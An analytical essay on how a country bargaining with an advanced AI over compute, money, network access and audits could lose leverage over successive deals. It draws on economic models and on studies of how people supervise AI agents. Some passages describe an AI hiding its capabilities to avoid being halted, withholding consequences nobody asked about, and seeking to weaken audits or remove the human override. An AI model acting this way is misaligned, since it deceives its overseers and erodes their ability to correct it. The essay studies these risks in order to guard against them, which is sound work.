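Telling the less aware party about a risk doesn't always help them. In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a house worth 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of losing 100 in value and a 1 per cent chance of losing 900. The owner knows only about the smaller loss until the insurer mentions the larger one. She may then decide that the larger loss is almost certain and pay a premium of about 896, although the insurer expects to pay out only 108. Filiz-Ozbay rules out this outcome by requiring the owner to ask why the insurer would have mentioned the larger loss if it were so likely. But an AI could frighten people into a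 bad deal by truthfully saying that something might happen.

Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, studies people in a better position because they know they have probably missed something. A buyer and a seller start from a standard design that may turn out to be wrong, and each can spend time and money looking for the flaw before signing. Whoever finds a better design can't charge for it, because describing it gives it away. Tirole finds that each side tends to look for bad news about its own position, and that a seller has little incentive to reveal problems with the design.

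Like the buyer in Tirole's model, a ministry could assume that the lease has a flaw, pay people to look for it, and demand a better price in the meantime. But in the model, both sides know how likely the design is to be wrong and how much that would cost, and lack only the details. The ministry may not know either figure. Thinking a clause through would also be far more expensive for the ministry than for the AI.

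Other models suggest that the people who most need to hear about a possibility are often the least likely to hear about it. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, study an employer whose workers may not realize everything they could do. Telling them gives them more options, but the employer must then spend more to keep them from choosing the wrong ones. The employer tells everyone if enough of them already know. Zhao, in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, finds that less aware investors delegate more projects to an expert, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware. If no one on the human side of a deal with an AI has thought of the consequence that matters, both models suggest that people would be among those least likely to be told about it.

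People might also fail to imagine how easily the AI could supply the cure. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider a buyer who has thought of every kind of supplier except the most efficient ones. No supplier has an incentive to tell her about them. A country in that position might give the AI a ten-year lease on the building when the AI would have supplied the cure for a one-year lease.

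In Filiz-Ozbay's model, competition can solve the problem. When several insurers know about the same dangers, there is an equilibrium in which they all offer full cover at cost and mention all of those dangers. If the unforeseen loss is large enough, the buyer always learns of at least one new danger. A country that gets only one offer lacks this protection, and rival AIs might not behave like rival insurers.

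The law could also require disclosure. Li, Peitz and Zhao find that when the number of firms is fixed, more information generally benefits consumers, even if firms would rather not provide it. But if firms can choose whether to enter the market, requiring full disclosure is not always better for consumers than a weaker rule that only makes them aware of what they had missed. For an AI's offers, even the weaker rule would be a large improvement, because officials would at least know which questions to ask.

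### What protects patients and investors?

People gain every day from dealing with those who know more than they do, so unequal knowledge alone is not enough to ruin a deal. Most patients couldn't name half of the ways an operation might go wrong, and most investors couldn't explain how their pension fund works, yet they are usually better off with a surgeon or a fund than without one.

A surgeon who earns the same fee whether or not the patient recovers has no special reason to prefer operations that do harm. This is the flat case in the worked example. Surgeons and fund managers may still recommend too much treatment or trading, so their patients and clients also rely on other protections, some of which would carry over to an AI better than others.

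Akerlof points out that a brand name gives customers a way to retaliate, because they can stop buying if the quality disappoints them. An AI that hoped to sell cures to forty countries would have a reason to treat the first one well. But harm damages a reputation only if people notice it in time. If the loss of control takes fifteen years to show, the other thirty-nine countries will already have signed because of the cure. And a country that has come to depend on the AI may be unable to stop buying from it.

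Liability would shift the risk to the AI or the company behind it, as a guarantee shifts the risk of a faulty washing machine to its maker. But a guarantee needs a standard of normal quality, and none exists for how much control a country should have left after ten years. Filiz-Ozbay notes that courts also struggle to establish that an insurer left something out on purpose, because that depends on what the insurer was thinking. An AI's developer might be able to keep records of the AI's predictions, which would make intent easier to establish. Collecting damages from a party that has become more powerful in the meantime would be harder, so money paid before the deal and held by a third party would be worth more than a promise to pay afterwards.

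Repetition can reveal a loss that no single case would, just as patients benefit from the experience of those who had the same operation before them. Thaler traces the idea of the winner's curse to three engineers at an oil company, who noticed in 1971 that firms had earned surprisingly little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, where the industry had by then bought more than a thousand leases. But experience of one kind of deal may not transfer to another. When experimenters asked managers of construction firms to bid in a laboratory auction, they did no better than students, apparently because they relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade. People will make small deals with AI, such as letting it run a firm's purchasing, often enough to learn from them. But those lessons may not apply when a country leases out its main data centre, which it does only once.

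Professional duty is the only one of these protections that deals directly with unawareness. A surgeon has to warn a patient about serious risks whether or not the patient asks. An AI under the same duty would have to tell the ministry about the electricity grid without being asked. Developers could try to train AI systems to do this, and it would help a lot if it worked. But when a surgeon stays silent, other surgeons can hold them accountable because they know what a competent colleague would have mentioned. Unless another AI or an adviser can foresee as much as the AI does, no one could tell whether it had left something out, and people would be relying on its good intentions.

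## How does one good deal weaken the next one?

A country that leases its data centre to an AI will have to bargain with it again when the lease runs out, and probably sooner, when the AI offers a second cure or a cheaper way to run the railways. The country gave up some of its leverage in the first deal, so it has less to bargain with in the second. This can happen even if both sides foresee everything, but unequal foresight makes it worse because the weaker side may not notice how much leverage it has lost.

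### Ten deals in a row

Suppose people receive total output multiplied by their leverage, and both start at 1. Each deal raises output but reduces people's leverage by a tenth. After ten deals, their leverage is down to 0.35, however much output has grown.

| | Leverage | People's payoff if output grows 5% per deal | People's payoff if output grows 15% per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
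| After 1 deal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| After 5 deals | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| After 10 deals | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.41 |

The break-even rate is about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, people lose from the first deal onwards and should refuse it, but a ministry that tracked output but not leverage would see ten successes in a row.

When each deal raises output by 15 per cent, people gain 3.5 per cent from it, so even a ministry that measured everything correctly would sign all ten. If later deals raise output by only 5 per cent, six more would leave people roughly where they started, and a seventh would leave them worse off. They would like to stop at ten, but whether they can depends on what happens when they refuse. With a leverage of 0.35, a breakdown in talks may hurt them more than another bad deal would.

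The figure of a tenth is arbitrary, and some deals might increase people's leverage, such as one in which the AI teaches them to inspect AI systems. The example shows only that people can grow richer with every deal while becoming less able to refuse the next one.

### Giving ground a slice at a time

States have the same problem when they bargain over land, because a country that cedes a province also loses taxes and recruits that would have helped it resist the next demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states dividing territory. Each year one of them, the proposer, names a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything, and the proposer's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before. Both states know all of this, so neither has better foresight.

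Fearon finds that the responder never fights, even though each concession invites another. This holds if the proposer can divide the territory as finely as it likes, a small slice changes the odds of winning only slightly, and neither state is risk-seeking. Each year the proposer asks for just enough to leave the responder indifferent between giving way and fighting. The responder can't credibly threaten a war over a thin enough slice.

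Suppose each state starts with half the territory and its chance of winning a war equals its share. A war would cost the responder as much as a year's income from the whole territory, and next year's income is worth 90 per cent as much as this year's. By Fearon's formula, the proposer gains 1 per cent of the territory every year. After forty years the responder has a tenth of the territory left, and eventually it has none.

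If land had no effect on military strength, the proposer would take 10 per cent in the first year and never get any more. When land does affect strength, the responder knows that a concession will weaken it later, so it gives up less in the first year, but it has to make that smaller concession again every year. The responder gives so little weight to the distant future that the two outcomes are worth exactly the same to it on the first day, though they would look very different to people living there fifty years later.

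Whether the slide ends in elimination depends on how sensitive the odds of winning are to territory. In the example, the odds change exactly in step with territory, and the proposer prevails only because it makes the offers. If the odds are more sensitive, the state that starts out smaller loses everything or nearly everything, even if it is the proposer. If they are less sensitive, the two states settle on a stable division. If the odds changed half as fast as territory, the slide would stop with the responder still holding 30 per cent. Fearon shows that similar patterns hold for almost any order of offers, as long as either state can choose to fight in any year and the border keeps moving in one direction.

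For the country with the data centre, the question is therefore how sharply each concession reduces its ability to resist the next request. Renting out floor space may hardly matter. Replacing continuous audits with yearly ones could matter a great deal, because without good audits the country may not know what else it has lost. (Why people might sell such things too cheaply is a separate problem.)

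In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the other side's power, as when an army retreats across a river that was its main defence. A state that foresees this may prefer to fight before it retreats. Similarly, a country might prefer to shut the AI down before making a concession that would cause such a jump, but its officials would first have to know which concession that was.

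### Why can't the stronger side promise to hold back?

The responder would give up some land if the proposer could make a binding promise to stop there. Fearon had already identified the inability to make such promises as a cause of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It can lead to war when one side expects to grow stronger, when striking first brings an advantage, or when the disputed thing is itself a source of power.

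*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism operates in all of these situations. One party is weak now but will be strong later. Its rival could attack today and secure a good share of everything, so to prevent an attack, the weak party has to promise the rival at least as much out of future income. Once the weak party has grown strong, though, it will want to break the promise, and nobody will be able to stop it. The rival foresees this and attacks while it can.

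According to Powell, this happens when power shifts by more than both sides would save by not fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and both sides are patient, talks fail when the rising party's chance of winning is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points. The same threshold applies to the river. In Fearon's version, a shift of any size could lead to war between sufficiently patient states, but Powell points out that this is because the losses from war there become negligible compared with a very long future.

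In a deal between a country and an AI, the country is the stronger party today, but the AI expects to gain power. Switching the AI off is the country's equivalent of attacking. Courts could enforce the AI's promises at first, but if it became more powerful than the courts, the contract would depend on its goodwill.

Governments create the same difficulty for their own citizens. In economics, the Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient arrangement whoever starts with the advantage. Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), argues that politics doesn't work this way, because people in power cannot bind their own future actions when no outside agency can force them to comply. A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this idea. Players generally reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves,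 even if one side had more of these than the other.

The rising party has one solution that requires no trust, which is to give up some of its future strength now, as a state does when it scraps a warship. An AI could, for example, accept a fixed limit on its computing. But it wanted the lease for the computing, so the limit might remove its reason to make the deal.

### When does an AI still need people?

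Mohseni puts these ideas into a model in which people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and people have everything, so their payoff is 0.63. If AI makes resources three times as productive, people need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before. This break-even share is x_h.

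The AI's output is its capability, κ, multiplied by its share, as long as people get at least x̄, the share that keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of that product. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it would lose nothing if they disappeared. Alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to people's payoff relative to its own output. If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI, and the AI loses a fraction γ of what it could produce at full strength.

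Take an AI that does not care about people at all. It produces κ(1 − *x*) with their cooperation and κθ without it, so it gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is more than x_h, and they must also get at least x̄. A division that leaves both better off than if they had never met therefore exists if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If x_h is a third and x̄ is smaller, the limit on θ is two-thirds. An AI with a θ of 0.5 could leave people anything between a third and a half, but one with a θ of 0.8 would leave them at most a fifth, which is less than they need. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a more capable AI doesn't threaten this kind of exchange unless it also becomes better at managing without people. As AI makes people more productive, x_h falls, so the exchange can continue with a more independent AI.

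People could also rely on being able to hurt the AI, which adds γ to the right-hand side of the condition. But γ is measured relative to the AI's output, so the power to destroy 10 units threatens half the output of an AI that produces 20 but only 1% of the output of one that produces 1,000. An AI that pays people only to avoid damage would also be better off without them, so the relationship would no longer benefit both sides.

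Even when a good division exists, people may not get it. Mohseni shows that as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people's payoff approaches the larger of what they would get if bargaining failed and what the AI must pay to keep them working. If failed bargaining would leave people with half of what they had before AI, and x̄ is 0.05, these amounts are 0.32 and 0.14. Their payoff therefore approaches 0.32, even if the AI can't produce anything without them.

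An earlier deal could change each of these quantities. When the AI uses its budget to rent computers abroad, θ rises, and when the country closes its care homes, δ rises. Mohseni proves that people's agreed share never goes up when θ, δ or the AI's bargaining power increases.

The AI's dependence on people also protects only those it can't replace. If several countries could each supply the same data centre, they would undercut one another until the winner got no more than it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite that controls what the AI needs stays above its old standard of living until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI isn't aligned at all. Everyone else already needs a well-aligned AI for that when θ is 0.5, though this gap comes from assuming that they bargain from a weaker position.

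### When should people call a halt?

In a two-period version of the model, people can halt the AI's development after the first period and keep the current agreement. Otherwise they bargain again with an AI that may be stronger and more independent. They halt if they expect the second agreement to give them less than the first. Halting can be wasteful, because a more capable AI might have produced enough to make both sides better off if it could have promised people their share in advance.

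Improving the AI's alignment does not necessarily solve this. Mohseni computed one example for a grid of possible second periods, and people halted wastefully in 65 per cent of them when the AI had no alignment. At an alignment of 0.8 the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the first agreement was better and people had more to lose by going on. The figure was still 43 per cent at 0.99, and wasteful halts disappeared only above about 0.995.

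This assumes that people can predict the second agreement. If the AI foresees more than they do, they could also make the opposite mistake and continue when they should stop. They also need to know how capable the AI has already become, which it has a reason to hide. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI, and tests catch half of all attempts at concealment. If the act of hiding is itself a loss of less than 50 to the AI, in Mohseni's model every AI that people would stop for being too capable pretends to be weaker. This result holds only if such AIs are rare enough that people still let apparently weak ones continue.

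Well-aligned AIs also hide abilities if they value continuing to exist, so people cannot judge an AI's alignment from catching it doing so. An honest AI would not fail a test on purpose, but it might never mention an ability that nobody had thought to test.

### What has Mohseni proved?

The theorems follow from the way the model is set up. Whether they describe real AI depends on further assumptions.

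| What follows in the model | What must also be true of the world |
|---|---|
| An uncaring AI and people can both gain only while θ is below the limit | AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable |
| A strong enough bargainer can push people below where they were before AI | AI's bargaining power and people's losses from a breakdown grow with capability |
| People halt an AI whose progress could have benefited both sides | Power shifts far enough, and the AI cannot bind itself |
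| Capable AIs hide their capability | People would halt them if they knew, and hiding is cheap |
| An independent AI must be almost perfectly aligned | The AI's goals are insatiable |

The assumption about independence is plausible but not certain. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case θ might never reach 1.

The last row needs the most caution. Once θ is 1, the AI leaves people a share only because it cares about them, and α must be at least κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63). If x_h is a third, this minimum is 0.35 when κ is 1 and 0.98 when κ is 100. But the formula assumes that a more capable AI finds ever more valuable uses for each unit of resources, compared with what people would do with it. An AI that wanted to run one laboratory well might have little use for extra resources. Mohseni tried many combinations of parameter values. Among those in which the AI was independent,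 strong in bargaining and able to inflict heavy losses, the median alignment required was 0.98 for insatiable goals and 0.51 for other goals. The units of α are arbitrary, so the contrast matters more than either number.

### Would a selfish AI look after people anyway?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubts that a superintelligence would take everything, even if it is stronger than people, indifferent to their welfare and intent on acquiring resources. If governments can punish theft, the AI trades. If they can't but rival AIs exist, people can move to whichever takes least. If there is only one AI and people can't escape it, it has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, because whatever reduces people's output also reduces what it can take from them later.

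Suppose such an AI could seize 100 from people this year but only 10 a year afterwards, because people who have lost everything produce little. Alternatively, it could tax people 40 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values each year at more than two-thirds of the year before. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that training AI systems to care only about the near future could backfire.

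Even an AI that deals with people only once might pay for what it takes. People could threaten to produce only what they need to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing, so the AI would have to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

An AI with no use for human output would have no reason to protect that output by taxing lightly, so Thompson also appeals to comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc and still leave the zinc to them, because its computing power would earn more on harder problems. The argument is sound, though limited, and it explains why a surgeon who types fast still employs a typist.

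Mohseni answers this argument, though without discussing Thompson's paper. Comparative advantage means that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. For people to do as well as before, what they add must be worth more than the resources they need. If they add 5 per cent to the AI's output but need 10 per cent of the resources to maintain their standard of living, the AI will not pay them enough. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites as a defender of the argument, concedes that starving people could be profitable if the same energy could make more AI. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

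The two papers also set different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they are as well off as before AI. People taxed forever by a patient autocrat could avoid catastrophe and still be worse off than before AI. Thompson acknowledges that people become worse off with each protection they lose.

A country could also bargain those protections away. Lighter audits make punishment harder, and a country whose hospitals depend on one AI can't easily switch to another. People can threaten to withhold their work only as long as the AI still needs it. So Thompson's argument is most reassuring before the first deal, and less reassuring after each deal that erodes these protections.

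The most hopeful possibility is that the AI's goals can be fully satisfied. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if people want only consumption, which a rich economy could supply cheaply. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with modest goals loses something if they change what it is doing. The more effective their oversight is, the more the AI must care about people to accept it. So the AI in the example might willingly supply the cure forever and still press for lighter audits.

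### What if the AI keeps its promises?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a deal in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of what it later controls. They don't think the AI would keep its promise, because by the time the share was due, people could no longer punish it for refusing. They also don't expect it to have a sense of honour, which they regard as a quirk of human evolution that training is unlikely to reproduce.

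Even if the young AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a false or mistaken one. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could trust each other by examining how the other makes decisions, but people can't read an AI well enough to do the same. They also suggest that a superintelligence might feel no more bound by its earlier promises than most adults do by promises they made at age four. This is a conjecture, and they accept that weaker AIs may keep their word. The verification problem is harder to answer because it applies even to a sincere AI.

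People's leverage fell to 0.35 even though the AI kept its word in all ten deals, delivering the growth each time and taking only what the contract allowed. People can rely on such an AI to honor the current agreement, but it has made no promise about the terms of the next one.

People could ask for such a promise. Mohseni finds that if the AI can commit itself to a future share, people no longer stop when continuing could have benefited both sides. The best time to ask is before the first deal, while the AI still has something to lose from a refusal. A ministry might demand that no later agreement leave the country worse off than if it had never met the AI, and a reliable AI would honour that. But in year ten, somebody would have to work out how the country would have fared without the AI, and by then the AI might be the only one able to do so.

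## Why would people give up compute, money and network access too cheaply?

A country that can't count on good terms in year ten could try to charge enough in year one to make up for it. It would need to price the four things the AI in the example asked for: the data centre, the budget, open network access and lighter audits. Some of these have market prices, and a ministry would probably start from those. They could be much too low, because an AI can do things with compute or money that no human buyer can.

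### What can an AI do with each concession?

A bank that leases a data centre can process its accounts faster, but it still needs months to hire more managers. An AI can use the machines to run more copies of itself. If each copy needs eight chips, a centre with 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies, all starting on the first day with the same skills and probably the same goals.

Money is useful to any buyer, so the AI has less of an advantage in using it. But a firm with a billion dollars to spend needs people to find suppliers, negotiate and check the results, and those people may not want what the owners want. An AI could spend part of the budget on renting more compute to run new copies of itself, and have them do the negotiating.

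The AI can use network access to find people to hire or persuade and machines to rent. A scientist with an internet connection might write to fifty people a day, while 10,000 copies of the AI could write to millions and follow up on every reply.

Lighter oversight, though not a resource, gives the AI time to do things that people would stop if they knew about them. A human tenant could also misuse the building between yearly audits, but one person doesn't get much done in eleven months, whereas ten thousand copies of the AI would do more than 9,000 years of work in that time.

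### Why might the market price be too low?

The rent for a data centre reflects the owner's costs and what another tenant would pay. Landlords charge more for risks they recognise, so a fireworks manufacturer pays more for a warehouse than a furniture shop does. But ordinary tenants don't reduce a country's control over its own affairs, so the normal rent includes nothing for that risk. A more capable AI might reduce that control, so an owner who charges it the normal rent could be charging too little.

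Sellers can also undercharge because they don't know the buyer's plans. A farmer and two hundred neighbours might each sell a field at the usual price of farmland to someone who is quietly buying up the site of a future airport. Each gets a fair price for a field, but together they have sold an airport site for the price of farmland. Many Russians similarly sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the 1990s.

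### Ten years of growth at 3 per cent a month

Suppose the AI earns enough from its machines to add 3 per cent to its computing capacity every month, and the new machines earn money at the same rate. After ten years it has 34.7 times its original capacity. An official who added up 120 increases of 3 per cent would expect 4.6 times. The mistake is hard to catch early, because after one year the true figure is 1.43 times and the official's estimate is 1.36 times.

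Economists call this mistake *exponential-growth bias*. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured it by asking a representative sample of Americans to compare the value of two investments and paying them for accuracy. They assume that a person who hears of growth at a rate *i* for *T* periods expects the original amount to be multiplied by

(1 + α*i*)^*T* + (1 − α)*iT*,

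where α is the person's accuracy. Someone with an α of 1 compounds correctly and expects 34.7 in the example. An α of 0.6 gives about 10, and an α of 0 gives 4.6. About a third of the sample had an α of 0, and 96 per cent were below 1. They took part online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend. Age and education made no difference, and neither did a graph designed to help.

The bias appears to affect what people do with their money. Stango and Zinman (2009) report in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* that more biased households borrow more, save less and benefit more from financial advice. Their measure comes from a 1983 American survey, which asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, then to say how much they would pay in total and what interest rate that implied. The most common total was $1,200, a simple interest rate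 of 20 per cent. The true rate is about 35 per cent, because the buyer repays part of the loan every month and owes only about half of it on average. In an early draft, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman count 3,066 people who gave a rate below even the simple rate, and 240 who gave a rate above it.

Regulation seems to have protected these borrowers. American law required lenders to state the true yearly rate, but regulators watched banks more closely than finance companies, especially after a reform weakened enforcement in 1981. In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), the same two economists find that more biased households then paid 3 to 4 percentage points more on loans from finance companies, but not significantly more on loans from banks. A ministry could similarly require the AI to state in any offer how much capacity it expects to have in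 year ten, and an honest AI would give its real estimate.

A ministry also employs economists, who would compound the percentages correctly in a spreadsheet. Their more likely mistake is not calculating growth at all, because the lease is for one building of a fixed size. The building can't hold 35 times as many machines, so the AI can grow at this rate only if it is free to spend its earnings on machines elsewhere. That depends on the budget and the network access, which other officials may be pricing. A long lease makes the mistake more expensive. Levy and Tasoff point out that commitments, which usually help impatient people, can hurt people with this bias by holding them to a plan based on a bad forecast.

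### Worth more together

Compute and network access are worth more to an AI together than separately. With only compute, it can think but do little outside the data centre, and with only network access, it can reach anyone but has few copies to do the work. Suppose each is worth 1 to the AI on its own and the two are worth 5 together. A country that sells them separately at those prices gets 2 and misses 60 per cent of the combined value.

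The price of each item should also depend on what the AI already has. Network access is worth 1 to an AI without compute and 4 to an AI with it. If the country leased the AI the data centre last year, it should now charge four times as much for network access as it would have before the lease, even if the AI's request is identical.

Four concessions can be combined in fifteen ways, counting each one alone. The treasury can value the budget and the energy ministry can value the data centre, but if each office values only its own item, nobody values the eleven combinations of two or more. Every office could get its own figure right and the total could still be far too low, even before the AI starts choosing how to package its requests.

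### How carefully do people grant access?

Before people installed an app, Android phones used to show them a list of the permissions it would get, such as access to their text messages. They could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 install an app in a laboratory. In both studies, 17 per cent paid attention to the list. In the laboratory study, 42 per cent did not know that permissions existed. Only 3 per cent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. However, 20 per cent of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel, and Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews.

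Government lawyers would read a lease more carefully than people read a list before installing a game, so the study is a better guide to small deals, in which users and firms give AI access to their mail, files and accounts.

More recent figures cover AI agents, which act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so Anthropic thinks they have changed how they supervise rather than stopped. That is plausible, though people can interrupt only when they notice something wrong. Among customers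 who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

Even when users approve each action, they may not be checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

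Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks through malicious text.

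The way an agent asks also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because people had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request gave too little information, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files. People seem to review whole plans more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of proposed plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections may just be changes of mind, but the difference is a reason to show officials all the concessions at once.

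In a user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made an error. An AI that worked flawlessly for years would never give people that reason to reconsider. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Some participants described agents that stayed inside their assigned workspace but still did more than the task required.

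When people can't keep up with requests for approval, another AI usually reviews them instead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative to user approval in commercial agents is often a language model that reviews the requests, and that users may have little or no control over this model. If the model catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6 per cent, switching to it is sensible. A ministry could replace its continuous audits with an AI reviewer for the same reason, and would then depend on whoever controlled that reviewer.

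There is less evidence about agents that handle money. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit were among the most independent uses Anthropic found, although it could not tell whether the trades were real. Claude rated them 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. A single trade is probably low-risk, but the rating covers one action at a time, so it leaves out what an agent could buy with a year's profits.

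### What is an unused veto worth?

Oversight has no market price, and its benefit is easy to miss because it is mostly *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose continuous audits cost $20 million a year more than yearly ones, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious problem. The problem does $500 million of damage if auditors catch it within a week and $5 billion if nobody notices until the yearly audit. Continuous audits then save an average of $45 million a year, more than twice their extra cost. But there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a serious problem. By then the country would have spent an extra $200 million on audits that found no serious problem, and a minister looking for savings would probably cut them.

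The AI, meanwhile, loses something to oversight every year. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an AI makes it less likely to achieve almost any goal that it considers settled. If finishing its work is worth 100 to the AI, and there is a 10 per cent chance that people will stop it halfway and it will lose 50, its average loss from the override is 5. The AI would give up anything worth less than 5 to remove the override, whether it was working on a cure or a theorem, but a ministry that considers the override unused might accept 1.

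Clark thinks this applies even to an AI that wants everyone to be well off. Harming people would defeat such an AI's goal, but it doesn't have to harm anyone to make them less likely to use the override. If it adds up welfare across the population, the people who hold the override also have very little effect on the total. In a country of 50 million, 500 auditors and ministers are 0.001 per cent of the population, so the total would barely fall even if the AI's influence made their lives worse.

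The calculation includes only the overseers' losses. But auditors hold their power on behalf of the whole country, so if citizens are worse off without it, all 50 million of them lose. A ministry makes a similar mistake if it values the audits at the auditors' salaries. Clark also assumes that the AI expects no benefit from being corrected. An AI that thinks it might be wrong has a reason to keep its overseers. Clark accepts that people disagree about how common settled goals are.

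### Would almost any AI want more resources?

Clark's argument belongs to a line of thought called *instrumental convergence*, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. They argue that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An AI that aims to cure diseases and one that aims to win at chess could both use more chips. If they are right, a ministry can't tell how much compute an AI will seek just from knowing that its goal is harmless.

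In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically that in many environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep options open. In a simple illustration, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the outcome it values most, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. They did not prove that every goal favors keeping options open, or that any particular AI will behave this way.

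Critics doubt that instrumental convergence supports the fears people base on it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of the claim, in which AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes this version. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Clark discusses, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping its options open, but not towards its own survival. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its strength isn't enough to predict what an AI will do.

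A ministry setting a price for chips can assume less about an AI than Thorstad's opponents do. If the AI has even a modest tendency to find uses for more chips, it would be willing to pay more than an ordinary tenant, so the usual rent would be too low. This doesn't show that the AI would use the chips to take control, and Thorstad's criticism is a good reason not to assume that it would.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a qualified defence of the idea that they would. It finds that several kinds of power are useful for a wide range of goals, though to different degrees, and that this usefulness is a better guide to what AI systems will do when they have a chance of near-absolute power. An AI renting a tiny share of the world's compute might therefore behave like any other customer. If so, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do with a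 third of the world's compute.

### How much does a small share matter?

AI companies already bid against each other for scarce compute, and they know what extra copies of a model can earn. If chips were worth far more to an AI than their rent, these companies would have a reason to bid the rent up. The market price of a data centre therefore probably includes most of its commercial value to an AI, though it doesn't account for any loss of control. Network access costs very little, and nobody trades audit rights. The country would therefore probably misjudge the value of audit rights the most and the data centre the least, even though the data centre would get most of the attention in negotiations.

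Fast growth also doesn't increase an AI's share if everyone else's capacity grows just as fast. An AI that starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's compute and adds 3 per cent to its capacity every month for ten years would still have 0.1 per cent if everyone else grew at the same rate.

| Monthly growth in the world's compute | The AI's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
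| 2% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 0.03% |

The AI's capacity is 34.7 times larger in every row, but its share ranges from 3.5 per cent to almost nothing. On these figures it could not dominate the rest of the world by computing power alone, and a country that refused the cure because of the 34.7 figure would also be making a mistake.

A ministry should therefore measure the AI's share of total capacity, counting any capacity the AI rents elsewhere, and decide which total to use. A data centre with 0.1 per cent of the world's compute could hold 40 per cent of a small country's, and the second figure is a better guide to whether the country could manage without it. The ministry would also need to know what the AI can combine that share with. Even 0.1 per cent could be too much if the machines also control the electricity grid, or if inspectors check them only once a year.

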